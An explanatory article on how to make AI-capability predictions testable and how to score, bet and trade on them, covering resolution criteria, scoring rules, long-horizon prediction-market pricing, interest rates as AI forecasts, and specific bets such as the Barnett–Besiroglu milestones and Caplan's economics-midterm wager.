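# Forecasting and betting on AI abilities that are hard to test

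## What a testable prediction about AI consists of

Forecasting AI abilities means stating in advance, in a form that other people can check, what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some date. Researchers do this in surveys, traders through market prices, and private individuals by betting against each other. Some abilities are easy to check, such as beating the world chess champion in a match. But much of the present disagreement is about abilities with no agreed test, such as writing a good novel, and about periods of about five years, in which both the systems and the tests change. Two people who make such a prediction can still disagree about who was right after the five years have passed.

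Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a website where the public forecasts future events, include a check that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. The claim "AI will soon write as well as people" fails this check. The clairvoyant might read every book of the next decade and still have no answer, because the claim doesn't specify what she should look for.

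### Adding the missing parts

A testable prediction must first specify the task. A prediction about whether AI can "write" could refer to anything from a birthday card to a trilogy. If it refers to a novel, one possible test is whether an AI can write a *New York Times* bestseller. Surveys have asked machine-learning researchers when this will happen, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2059 in a 2016 survey and by 2034 in a 2019 survey. The test is convenient because anyone can look up the bestseller list, but the list measures sales, which depend on publicity as well as the quality of the writing.

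A testable prediction also specifies which people the AI is compared with. The median adult has probably never finished writing a short story, so "as well as people" might be a very low bar or, if the people are prize-winning novelists, a very high one. The prediction should also say whether the system is a model working from a single prompt, a model with extra training for the job, or a model whose drafts are repaired by a human editor. These choices can reverse the answer, and so can the choice of readers who judge the writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared AI models of the GPT-4o generation with writers trained in graduate creative-writing programs, on passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. When the models worked from prompts, readers with the same graduate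 training strongly preferred the human passages for quality, while college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI ones. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages.

A prediction should state how many drafts the system gets and who chooses among them. A system with a 1% chance of writing an excellent manuscript on each try has about a 63% chance of writing at least one in a hundred tries (1 − 0.99^100). If a human editor then reads all hundred drafts and picks the best one, part of the achievement belongs to the editor.

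"Soon" has to become a date. Forecasters call the time between making a prediction and its due date the horizon.

Someone then has to decide whether the predicted event happened. That decision is the resolution, the written rules for making it are the resolution criteria, and the person, panel, platform or program that applies them is the resolver. A 2026 dispute shows why a prediction should name its resolver. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that a detection program, Pangram, flagged a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as machine-written, and that the author denied using AI. According to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, the foundation behind the prize investigated, said it was satisfied that he had not used AI, and made him the overall winner. If someone had predicted that an AI-written story would win a major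 prize that year, this story would count if the resolver were Pangram but not if it were the foundation.

The last part is a probability, without which a prediction can be right or wrong but cannot express doubt. With everything in place, and with numbers chosen only for illustration, the claim might read:

> By 31 December 2031, a publicly available AI system will write a novel of at least 60,000 words from a prompt of at most 200 words, with no human editing. At least three of five named fiction editors, reading without knowing who wrote what, will judge it at least as good as an unpublished novel by a past Booker Prize finalist. The system gets three attempts, the editors read all three, and one success is enough. The probability that this happens is 35%.

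Even a carefully worded prediction will have gaps. For example, an editor may die, or no finalist may agree to lend a manuscript. Metaculus advises question writers to think through such cases beforehand and to name a substitute for any source that might disappear.

### The gap between the claim and the event

The event in that paragraph is an operationalization, a concrete, checkable event that stands in for a broad claim. The event can happen even if the claim is false, or fail to happen even if the claim is true.

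A predicted event can happen even though the claim it was meant to test is false. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, calls this a spurious resolution. One of its examples is the question of whether a government will nationalize an AI lab. The answer would technically be yes if the United States took over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, because Ford does some research on self-driving cars. Similarly, a French competition for fiction written with AI, the Prix Pascal, opened in 2026 with a winner due in early December (The New Indian Express, *Creative Commons in machine age*, 2026). If a winner is named on time, the prediction that "a work written by AI will win a literary prize by the end of 2026" would count as correct, even though AI had not beaten any human author. Even a win against human authors could mislead, because judges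 can be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* raises the possibility that AI will win prizes before it writes well.

The reverse failure occurs when a claim comes true but the event that would confirm it never happens. According to Euronews (2025), the trust that runs New Zealand's main book awards now bars AI material of any kind, and the organizers disqualified two books because their covers contained AI-generated images. Even if a machine wrote the best novel in the country's history, an honest entrant could not win that prize with it. The party responsible for confirming an event can also cause this failure. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil) describes a market contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined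 to give it, so the contract resolved No.

Tighter wording does not fix this. The missile contract resolved wrongly because its clear wording left no other option. Gil distinguishes an ambiguous question, which leaves people unsure how it should resolve, from a misaligned one, whose literal wording departs from its intent. Gil notes that removing the ambiguity can make the misalignment worse, because a trusted arbiter is no longer free to follow the intent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a related trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which the most important questions may take decades to resolve rigorously. As a partial remedy, both Gil and Metaculus recommend asking about several different events that each bear on the claim. For example, a blind reading panel, a bestseller list and a publisher's contract are unlikely to mislead in the same direction.

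### A ladder of testability

The gap is narrow for some tasks and wide for others. Five tasks, from the easiest to test to the hardest, show the range:

1. A chess match: the rules fix the result, and the players can repeat the match tomorrow.
2. A marked exam: a marking scheme settles most answers, and examiners settle the rest.
3. A picture that must match a prompt: anyone can look for the fox and the lipstick, but people differ over borderline cases, as they did in a bet on image models.
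4. A prize-quality novel: expert readers need days to reach a verdict, and they may not share it.
5. A wedding organized from start to finish, a task that one published forecast includes: success spreads over months and many people, and hardly anyone will stage one as a test.

The first difficulty with the upper rungs is that they depend on taste. The Booker Prize Foundation's *Enter the Booker Prize* states that the award goes to the best eligible work "in the opinion of the judges", and there is no further fact to check that opinion against. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how far their readers agreed about the quality of the prompted passages, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Trained readers scored 0.41 and general readers 0.08, so a verdict from one or two general readers would have been close to random.

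The time needed to judge a novel is a more mundane problem. Those readers judged passages of 450 words at most, and a 100,000-word novel is more than two hundred times as long. Prize committees cope by eliminating most entries early, even when the entries are short stories. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) describes how readers and then a five-judge panel reduced 7,806 Commonwealth entries to 200, then 25, then five. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which rules out questions that require reading a novel.

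Attempts at hard-to-test tasks are also rare. A chess program can play thousands of games overnight, but couples will seldom let an AI organize their wedding just to settle a forecast, and only publishers may enter books for the Booker Prize. When nobody tries a task, a forecast about AI's ability becomes a forecast about people's interest in trying. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of predicting when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were entering the yearly competition, and performance in it had even declined over the years, so the date depended on whether a capable team would try and hardly at all on how hard the game is for a computer.

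Rare attempts are a problem because an AI may be able to do something that nobody has seen it do, and most people who argue about AI care about what it can do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. They told the researchers to ignore whether any lab would choose to. That is a sensible survey question, but no resolver can observe what a lab could have done. A resolver can confirm an ability once someone demonstrates it, but can conclude very little from the lack of a demonstration.

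A prediction that has to be settled must be about an observable event, and the probability of that event should be lower than the probability of the ability itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a system able to organize a wedding will exist by 2031, and a 50% chance that, if it does, somebody will show this in a public attempt. The forecast for the observable event is then 35%. A second forecaster who agrees about the technology but expects every wedding planner in the country to try it will give a figure near 70%. The figures differ because the forecasters expect wedding planners to behave differently, though the gap could be mistaken for a disagreement about AI.

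### Scoring the probability

Once a prediction has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The older of the two common rules, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. For a yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that half of that sum is now commonly called the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the halved version and 0.5 on the original, so readers need to know which version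 a published score uses.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. As with the Brier score, lower is better, but the logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. A forecast of 100% would get an infinite logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

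Suppose Ana gives 80% to the novel prediction and Ben gives 20%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Ben, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she really holds. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects chance and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects a score of 0.24, and exaggerating to 100% worsens it to 0.40. The statistician David Aldous uses this split to study how well tournaments identify the best forecasters.

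Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 80% happen about 80% of the time, events given 30% happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when the forecasters had given 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They were overconfident and could correct this by adjusting their scale. But good calibration does not prove skill. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second about 0.25.

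None of this can be done with a single outcome. If the novel appears, Ben will look foolish, but events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen one time in five, and this may have been one of them. If the true chance was 60%, Ana's forecast was closer, with an expected Brier score of 0.28 against Ben's 0.40, but Ben would still score better than her 40% of the time.

Asking more questions makes it easier to tell which forecaster is better, but only slowly. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster always knew the true probabilities and others saw them with varying amounts of noise. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half that noise did so about 24% of the time. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it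 takes around 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. The Metaculus simulation suggests that this is often too few, because with 100 questions a standard statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

Those numbers are hard to reach with five-year predictions. Someone who makes ten a year waits about fifteen years for the hundredth result. The simulation also used independent questions, but predictions about AI are seldom independent. If progress stalls, AI may fail at the novel, the wedding and the exam for the same reason, and a hundred resolved questions will then provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

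## What a bet reveals, and what a five-year wait does to it

A scoring rule separates skill from luck only after a long series of forecasts. A bet puts money at risk on a single prediction, so it is a quicker way to find out whether people mean what they say. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) complained that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story and too rarely for being right. He proposed that scientists settle disputes through markets in which anyone could bet on the disputed claim.

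In his design, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if the claim turns out true, and the other if it turns out false, so the bank takes no risk. A buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other. If the "true" coupon trades at $3.20, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 32%. Today's prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, work much the same way.

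In such a market, Hanson would let the judges rule that a claim is too vague to decide, and would have its author bet that they won't. An author who words a claim badly would then lose money. If traders make their trades public, anyone can also work out how well each of them has done, however eloquent they are. Hanson imagines Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries thought his 1915 theory of continental drift impossible, offering a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance that he would be proved right. His critics would have had to bet against him or let his estimate stand.

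Marginal Revolution (2015) describes how the proposal helped inspire a market, run by economists at the Stockholm School of Economics, on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Those bets are convenient to settle because researchers can repeat the experiment, but there is no comparable test for the quality of a novel. Hanson answers that peer review also needs someone to judge quality, so a subject that is hard to bet on is also hard for academics to assess by other means. His judges could also give partial verdicts. If they found a claim 70% true, the "true" coupon would pay $7, which might suit a panel of editors who disagree about a manuscript.

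### What an accepted bet shows

Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b* and believes the chance of winning is *p*. The expected gain is p × b − (1 − p) × a, which is zero when *p* equals the break-even probability, a / (a + b). Someone who cares only about the expected money should accept the bet if *p* is above the break-even probability and refuse if it is below.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 on such growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The break-even probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. At face value, the first group puts the chance of such growth at 20%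 or more, and the second puts it at 20% or less.

Those are only bounds, since two sides who believed 21% and 19% would accept this bet, and so would two who believed 95% and 1%. To learn more, an observer would have to offer each side a series of bets at different odds and see where it stopped accepting.

Even the bounds assume that people care only about expected money, and most people are also averse to risk. In a common model of risk aversion, doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to her however rich she is. Under that model, someone with $100,000 should stake $60,000 to win $240,000 only if she thinks her chance of winning is at least 43%, although the break-even probability is 20%. If she staked $10,000 to win $40,000, 24% would be enough.

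Small stakes therefore keep the bound close to the break-even probability, but they make other motives more important. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who couldn't interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles and began betting on the weather to gain publicity. The bookmaker William Hill took his bets for the same reason. Someone who stakes $100 at even odds and values the attention at $50 breaks even with only a 25% chance of winning. Payouts to charity have a similar effect. In the ten-to-one bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, the loser pays a charity, and people who donate anyway may hardly mind losing.

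Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence of belief. Hanson himself advises people to decline a stranger's bet on an odd subject, because the offer suggests the stranger knows something they don't.

### Why a wrong price can last for years

A trader who buys a contract ties up her money until the contract settles or she sells it. At 5% interest, $1 paid in five years is worth about $0.78 today, because $0.78 invested now would grow to $1 by then. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs $0.50 when the true chance is 60%. The buyer expects to gain 10 cents per contract whether it settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, that comes to 3.7% a year, which is less than the 4% yield on a much safer bond.

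The problem is worse for unlikely events. Suppose a five-year Yes contract costs $0.10 and the event has a 2% chance of happening. Yes costs five times its expected payout, so a trader who knows the true chance could buy No at $0.90. Her expected payout is $0.98, a gain of 8.9% in total but only about 1.7% a year. She would earn more by leaving her money in the bank at 5%, so the wrong price can persist.

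Even a trader who was certain that the event would not happen would earn only 2.1% a year by buying No at $0.90 and holding it for five years. For No to pay 5% a year, the Yes price would have to be at least about $0.22. So Yes can trade at 10 or 20 cents in a five-year market on an AI achievement even if many informed traders think the achievement is nearly impossible.

Hanson points out that traders don't have to wait. People buy bonds that mature in forty years without expecting to hold them that long, because they can sell at any time. This helps a trader who expects others to come to agree with her. But selling doesn't remove the cost of waiting, because the next buyer has to wait too. If our trader sold her No contract after one year, a buyer who shared her 2% estimate and wanted 5% interest would pay at most $0.81, less than the $0.90 she paid.

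Page and Clemen (2013) model this reasoning in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Let *b* be what $1 invested elsewhere would grow to by the due date. A trader buys Yes only if her probability of Yes is above the Yes price times *b*, and buys No only if her probability of No is above the No price times *b*. Over five years at 5% a year, *b* is about 1.28, so if Yes and No each cost $0.50, anyone who puts the probability of Yes between 36% and 64% has no reason to trade.

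Waiting costs more for buyers of the expensive side of a contract, because they lock up more money. A two-cent pricing error is worth 10% of the stake to someone who buys Yes for 20 cents, but 2.5% to someone who buys No for 80 cents. Buyers of the expensive side therefore drop out faster, and the price moves towards 50 cents. As a result, prices in long-dated markets should be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

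### Evidence from real markets

Page and Clemen tested this on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. Events priced at $0.20 happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at $0.80 happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before expiry. Buying above 50 cents and selling below it earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data, but a discount rate of 25% would eliminate the profit.

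These results support the model, but they don't show how large the bias is over five years, because the longest of the Intrade markets ran for 649 days. As Maresca notes, less information is available about distant events, which could also make their prices less accurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the wider research on calibration in prediction markets as broadly positive but mixed.

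Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to separate the cost of waiting from doubt about the outcome. They used contracts with outcomes that hardly anyone doubted on Polymarket, a large prediction market. For months, a No contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost around $0.96. A buyer would earn 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price could be four cents below the $1 payout even if no trader believed he would return.

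Gebele and Matthes calculate a contract's price by multiplying the probability of its outcome by a discount for the delay. If a No contract costs $0.90 and the discount factor is 0.95, the implied chance of No is about 95%, which leaves 5% for Yes even though a Yes contract costs $0.10. Near-certain contracts tended to be cheaper the further they were from settlement, and adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. They acknowledge that there may still be some real doubt about the outcomes of these contracts, in which case their method overstates the discount.

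Maresca's simulation suggests a much smaller effect. He had language models trade contracts that settled in either four days or two years and gave them the same information in both cases. The longer wait added a pricing bias of only 0.72 percentage points. An extension of an earlier theoretical model had predicted about 6 points, and Page and Clemen's data implied 4.7 to 10.9. One explanation is that most of the bias in real markets has other causes. But language models may not trade as people do, and they did not have to wait two years for their money.

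### Paying people to wait

Paying interest on open positions is the most direct remedy. In Maresca's simulation, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day market. Kalshi, another large prediction market, began paying interest in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Polymarket lists an annual reward of 4% on selected markets, and Kalshi lists a standard rate of 3.5%.

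If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and 4% on their position, they give up only about 1% a year by holding it. In the earlier example, someone certain of No would then buy No once Yes cost more than about 5 cents, instead of 22.

Many traders want more than a bank rate, however. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* welcomes the interest payments but notes that a diversified set of stocks earns about 7% a year on average. Page and Clemen found the bias on Intrade even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. They suggest that successful traders had better uses for their money, such as a series of short-term bets. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket has paid interest for five years yet, so nobody has seen how a five-year contract behaves when interest is paid throughout.

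A platform can also lend traders the money they have tied up, as the play-money site Manifold has done with interest-free loans. A platform that used real money would have to recover the loans from traders who lost.

Hanson's own solution was to invest the stakes. The two sides could bet shares in a fund instead of dollars, and the winner would collect the shares along with any growth. This works well if the fund's value is unrelated to the question, but for AI the two might be related. Suppose two people bet equal numbers of shares on whether an AI breakthrough will happen, and the shares would triple in value if it did but otherwise stay the same. The person betting on the breakthrough would stand to win three times as much as she could lose, so her break-even probability in dollars would be 25% instead of 50%.

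### Collecting after five years

Two people who trust each other don't have to lock up money if they pay only when the bet settles. The delay and inflation then reduce the value of both stakes by the same proportion, so the break-even probability stays the same. With inflation of 3% a year, $100 paid in five years is worth about $86 in today's money.

The problem then becomes whether the loser will pay. Suppose Ana stakes $60 against Ben's $240, and she thinks there's a one-in-four chance that he won't pay if he loses. Her expected winnings if she's right are then $180, so her break-even probability rises from 20% to 25%. The risk is greater if the event makes Ben less able to pay, for example because he loses his job to the AI system he bet against. Ana and Ben could give their stakes to a third party, but then they would lose the use of the money for five years unless the third party invested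 it.

A bettor may also die before the bet is due. Unless the terms cover this, the winner may have to persuade the loser's family to pay for a bet they have never heard of.

### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who bets that everyone will be dead by the due date can't benefit from a payment made then. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity, solved this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface.

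The terms also cover more ordinary risks. If the government retires the consumer price index or the index becomes unreliable, the parties will agree on another or ask a third party to choose. If Caplan dies, his heirs collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him. Even so, one commenter on Caplan's post thought the main uncertainty was whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

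The $100 doubles over about 13 years, so the break-even probability depends on interest. If *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, Yudkowsky breaks even when the chance of doom is 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2, which is 50% only if *r* is zero.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance that AI ends the world by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting. He wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the deal differed from any other loan.

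We can infer even less about Yudkowsky's beliefs from the bet. He explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on human survival. He warned that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the odds, so it isn't good evidence that he gave doom by 2030 a probability of at least 35%, or 50%.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second bet with the same 2030 deadline. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives. Prepayment gives the pessimist extra money to spend before the end. But he has to keep enough to repay the debt if he is wrong, and whatever he keeps reduces what he gains from being right.

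Prosperity can also make winnings less valuable. Hanson noted in 1990 that few people would bet that technology would soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the economy for good or ill, wins $5,000 if any of several dramatic changes occurs, including a fourfold rise in world output.

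If Karnofsky became four times richer along with everyone else, an extra $5,000 would be worth about a quarter as much to him, under the model of risk aversion used above. With equal stakes, someone betting on such a boom would need to think it at least 80% likely, instead of 50%. The same effect makes the other side of the bet more attractive, so observers could easily overestimate how sceptical the sceptics are.

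The size of this problem depends on the event. If the person betting on 15% growth became only 15% richer, the break-even probability in the 2033 growth bet would rise from 20% to about 22%. The problem would barely affect a bet on whether AI can write a good novel, because $100 would still buy roughly the same things in a world with better machine-written novels.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

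Betting contracts are a tiny part of the financial system. If investors expected AI to greatly accelerate economic growth or kill everyone, that belief should also affect how much they save, and therefore interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) makes this argument.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarcer, and real interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. A textbook formula for the real rate is

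r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no chance of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10%, it would be 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 8% would have the same effect with no extra growth.

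In the online post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Investors who believe markets are underestimating it can bet on that view by selling long-term bonds short. They profit as soon as other investors change their minds and rates rise, so they don't have to wait for the AI to arrive and can collect their winnings before any catastrophe it might cause.

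One objection is that growth may not reduce people's desire to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI merely gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in the future will be worth less to them. But if it creates new things they badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they may want to save more now to afford them.

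The part of the argument about extinction also depends on how people respond to risk. Someone who thinks there's a 30% chance of extinction might still save for the 70% chance that she'll need a pension. She may also be reluctant to take on large debts that would ruin her if she survived. The formula assumes that people adjust their saving to such risks consistently, which ordinary savers may not do.

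Fear of losing jobs to AI could raise interest rates even if it makes people save more, which would normally lower them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a version of this fear. In the model, automation redirects wages to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without the competition. This strengthens the case that widespread expectations of transformative AI would show up in interest rates, although the result comes from a calibrated model, not from observations of savers.

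High rates would be harder to interpret than low ones, since government borrowing or a fall in saving for other reasons could also raise them. Interest rates also can't settle most disagreements about particular abilities. An AI could write a prizewinning novel or organize a wedding without noticeably changing world economic growth, so bond investors would have no reason to react.

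## Bets settled by exams, benchmarks and contests

People who disagree about an AI ability can avoid many arguments over the result of a bet by using an existing test, with its rules and graders. One of the earliest bets about AI used a chess match. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of its day, and won 3.5 to 1.5. Everyone accepted the result, and Levy collected his money. A program called Deep Thought beat him 4 to 0 in 1989, so he would have lost the same bet with a 25-year deadline.

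More recent bets have relied on exams, contests and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

### Seven milestones and two early concessions

In April 2022 a post on the web forum LessWrong claimed that AI systems had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied that this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by January 1, 2026. Later that year Barnett reviewed the list and explained where he thought he had gone wrong.

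| Milestone | What counted | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A huge training run | Over 10^30 computing operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily reach this |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
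| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems on the first try | Incorrect programs could pass all the test cases |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | A gold medal may be easier to get than he had assumed |
| A dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Probably still right |
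| Tesla's self-driving software | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu's bet that at most one of seven milestones would occur was riskier than it looks. If each milestone had a 25% chance and they were independent, at least two would occur about 56% of the time, and Barnett and Besiroglu would expect to lose. The bet made sense for them only if they thought most of the milestones were quite unlikely.

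They also offered a version that ran until 2030, in which the other side would stake $3 for every $1 of theirs and so would need a 75% chance of winning to break even. One commenter objected that the original post had given its claim only about a 30% chance, so its author could stand by it and still refuse both bets. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should think the milestones much more likely than that.

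The post's author had a different picture of how AI would become dangerous. He imagined a system that was extremely good at writing software but understood little about the physical world, and that might take off before robots could handle plates without dropping them. He thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely in that scenario, though the two mathematics milestones were plausible. The two sides therefore disagreed about how well the milestones represented the claim, which the bet couldn't settle.

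Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose and thought that any win would probably be on a technicality. He did not claim that two milestones had already occurred. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had scored above 80% in all 57 subjects. One of the winners accepted the payment but reserved the right to reverse it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

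In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett blamed his mistake on underestimating how fast AI would progress and not thinking carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

Barnett should expect dangerous AI sooner if he lost because progress was faster than he expected, but he has less reason to if he lost because he chose easy milestones. He seems to have accepted both explanations in part. Over about two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that, having lost, he should accept the claim he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, because regulation, war and other obstacles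 could delay that transformation even after impressive software exists.

When a bettor concedes early, the bet is settled by the loser's forecast of the outcome rather than by the outcome itself. That saves years of waiting, but nobody has to check whether the event happened. In early 2025, traders on the Manifold market, which followed the bet's original terms, still gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning, although both had already conceded. Anyone who uses such a bet as evidence should record it as a concession and check the milestones separately.

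Conceding early also costs money. Someone with $500 at stake at even odds and an 8% chance of winning expects to lose $420 by waiting, but loses $500 by conceding. People who concede early accept the larger loss to gain a reputation for honesty, or to stop having to think about the bet.

### An economist's midterms

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his labor economics midterm, and it had scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that he saw little reason to make an exception for AI. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets, according to *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (Barnett, 2023).

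By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six.

Caplan grades the exams he has bet on, so Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another economist. Tabarrok can exclude an exam that he considers flawed or unfairly graded, and Caplan's next most recent midterm then replaces it. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

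Barnett paid his $500 in advance. Under the terms, Caplan "owes" $500 if he loses, but it is unclear whether he must also return Barnett's stake. If not, Barnett can at best break even. The two men presumably agree on what they meant, but a third party settling the bet would have to guess.

About three months later, a reader of Caplan's blog ran the same exam through GPT-4. Caplan (2023), *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reports a score of 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. He wrote that base rates had clearly failed him.

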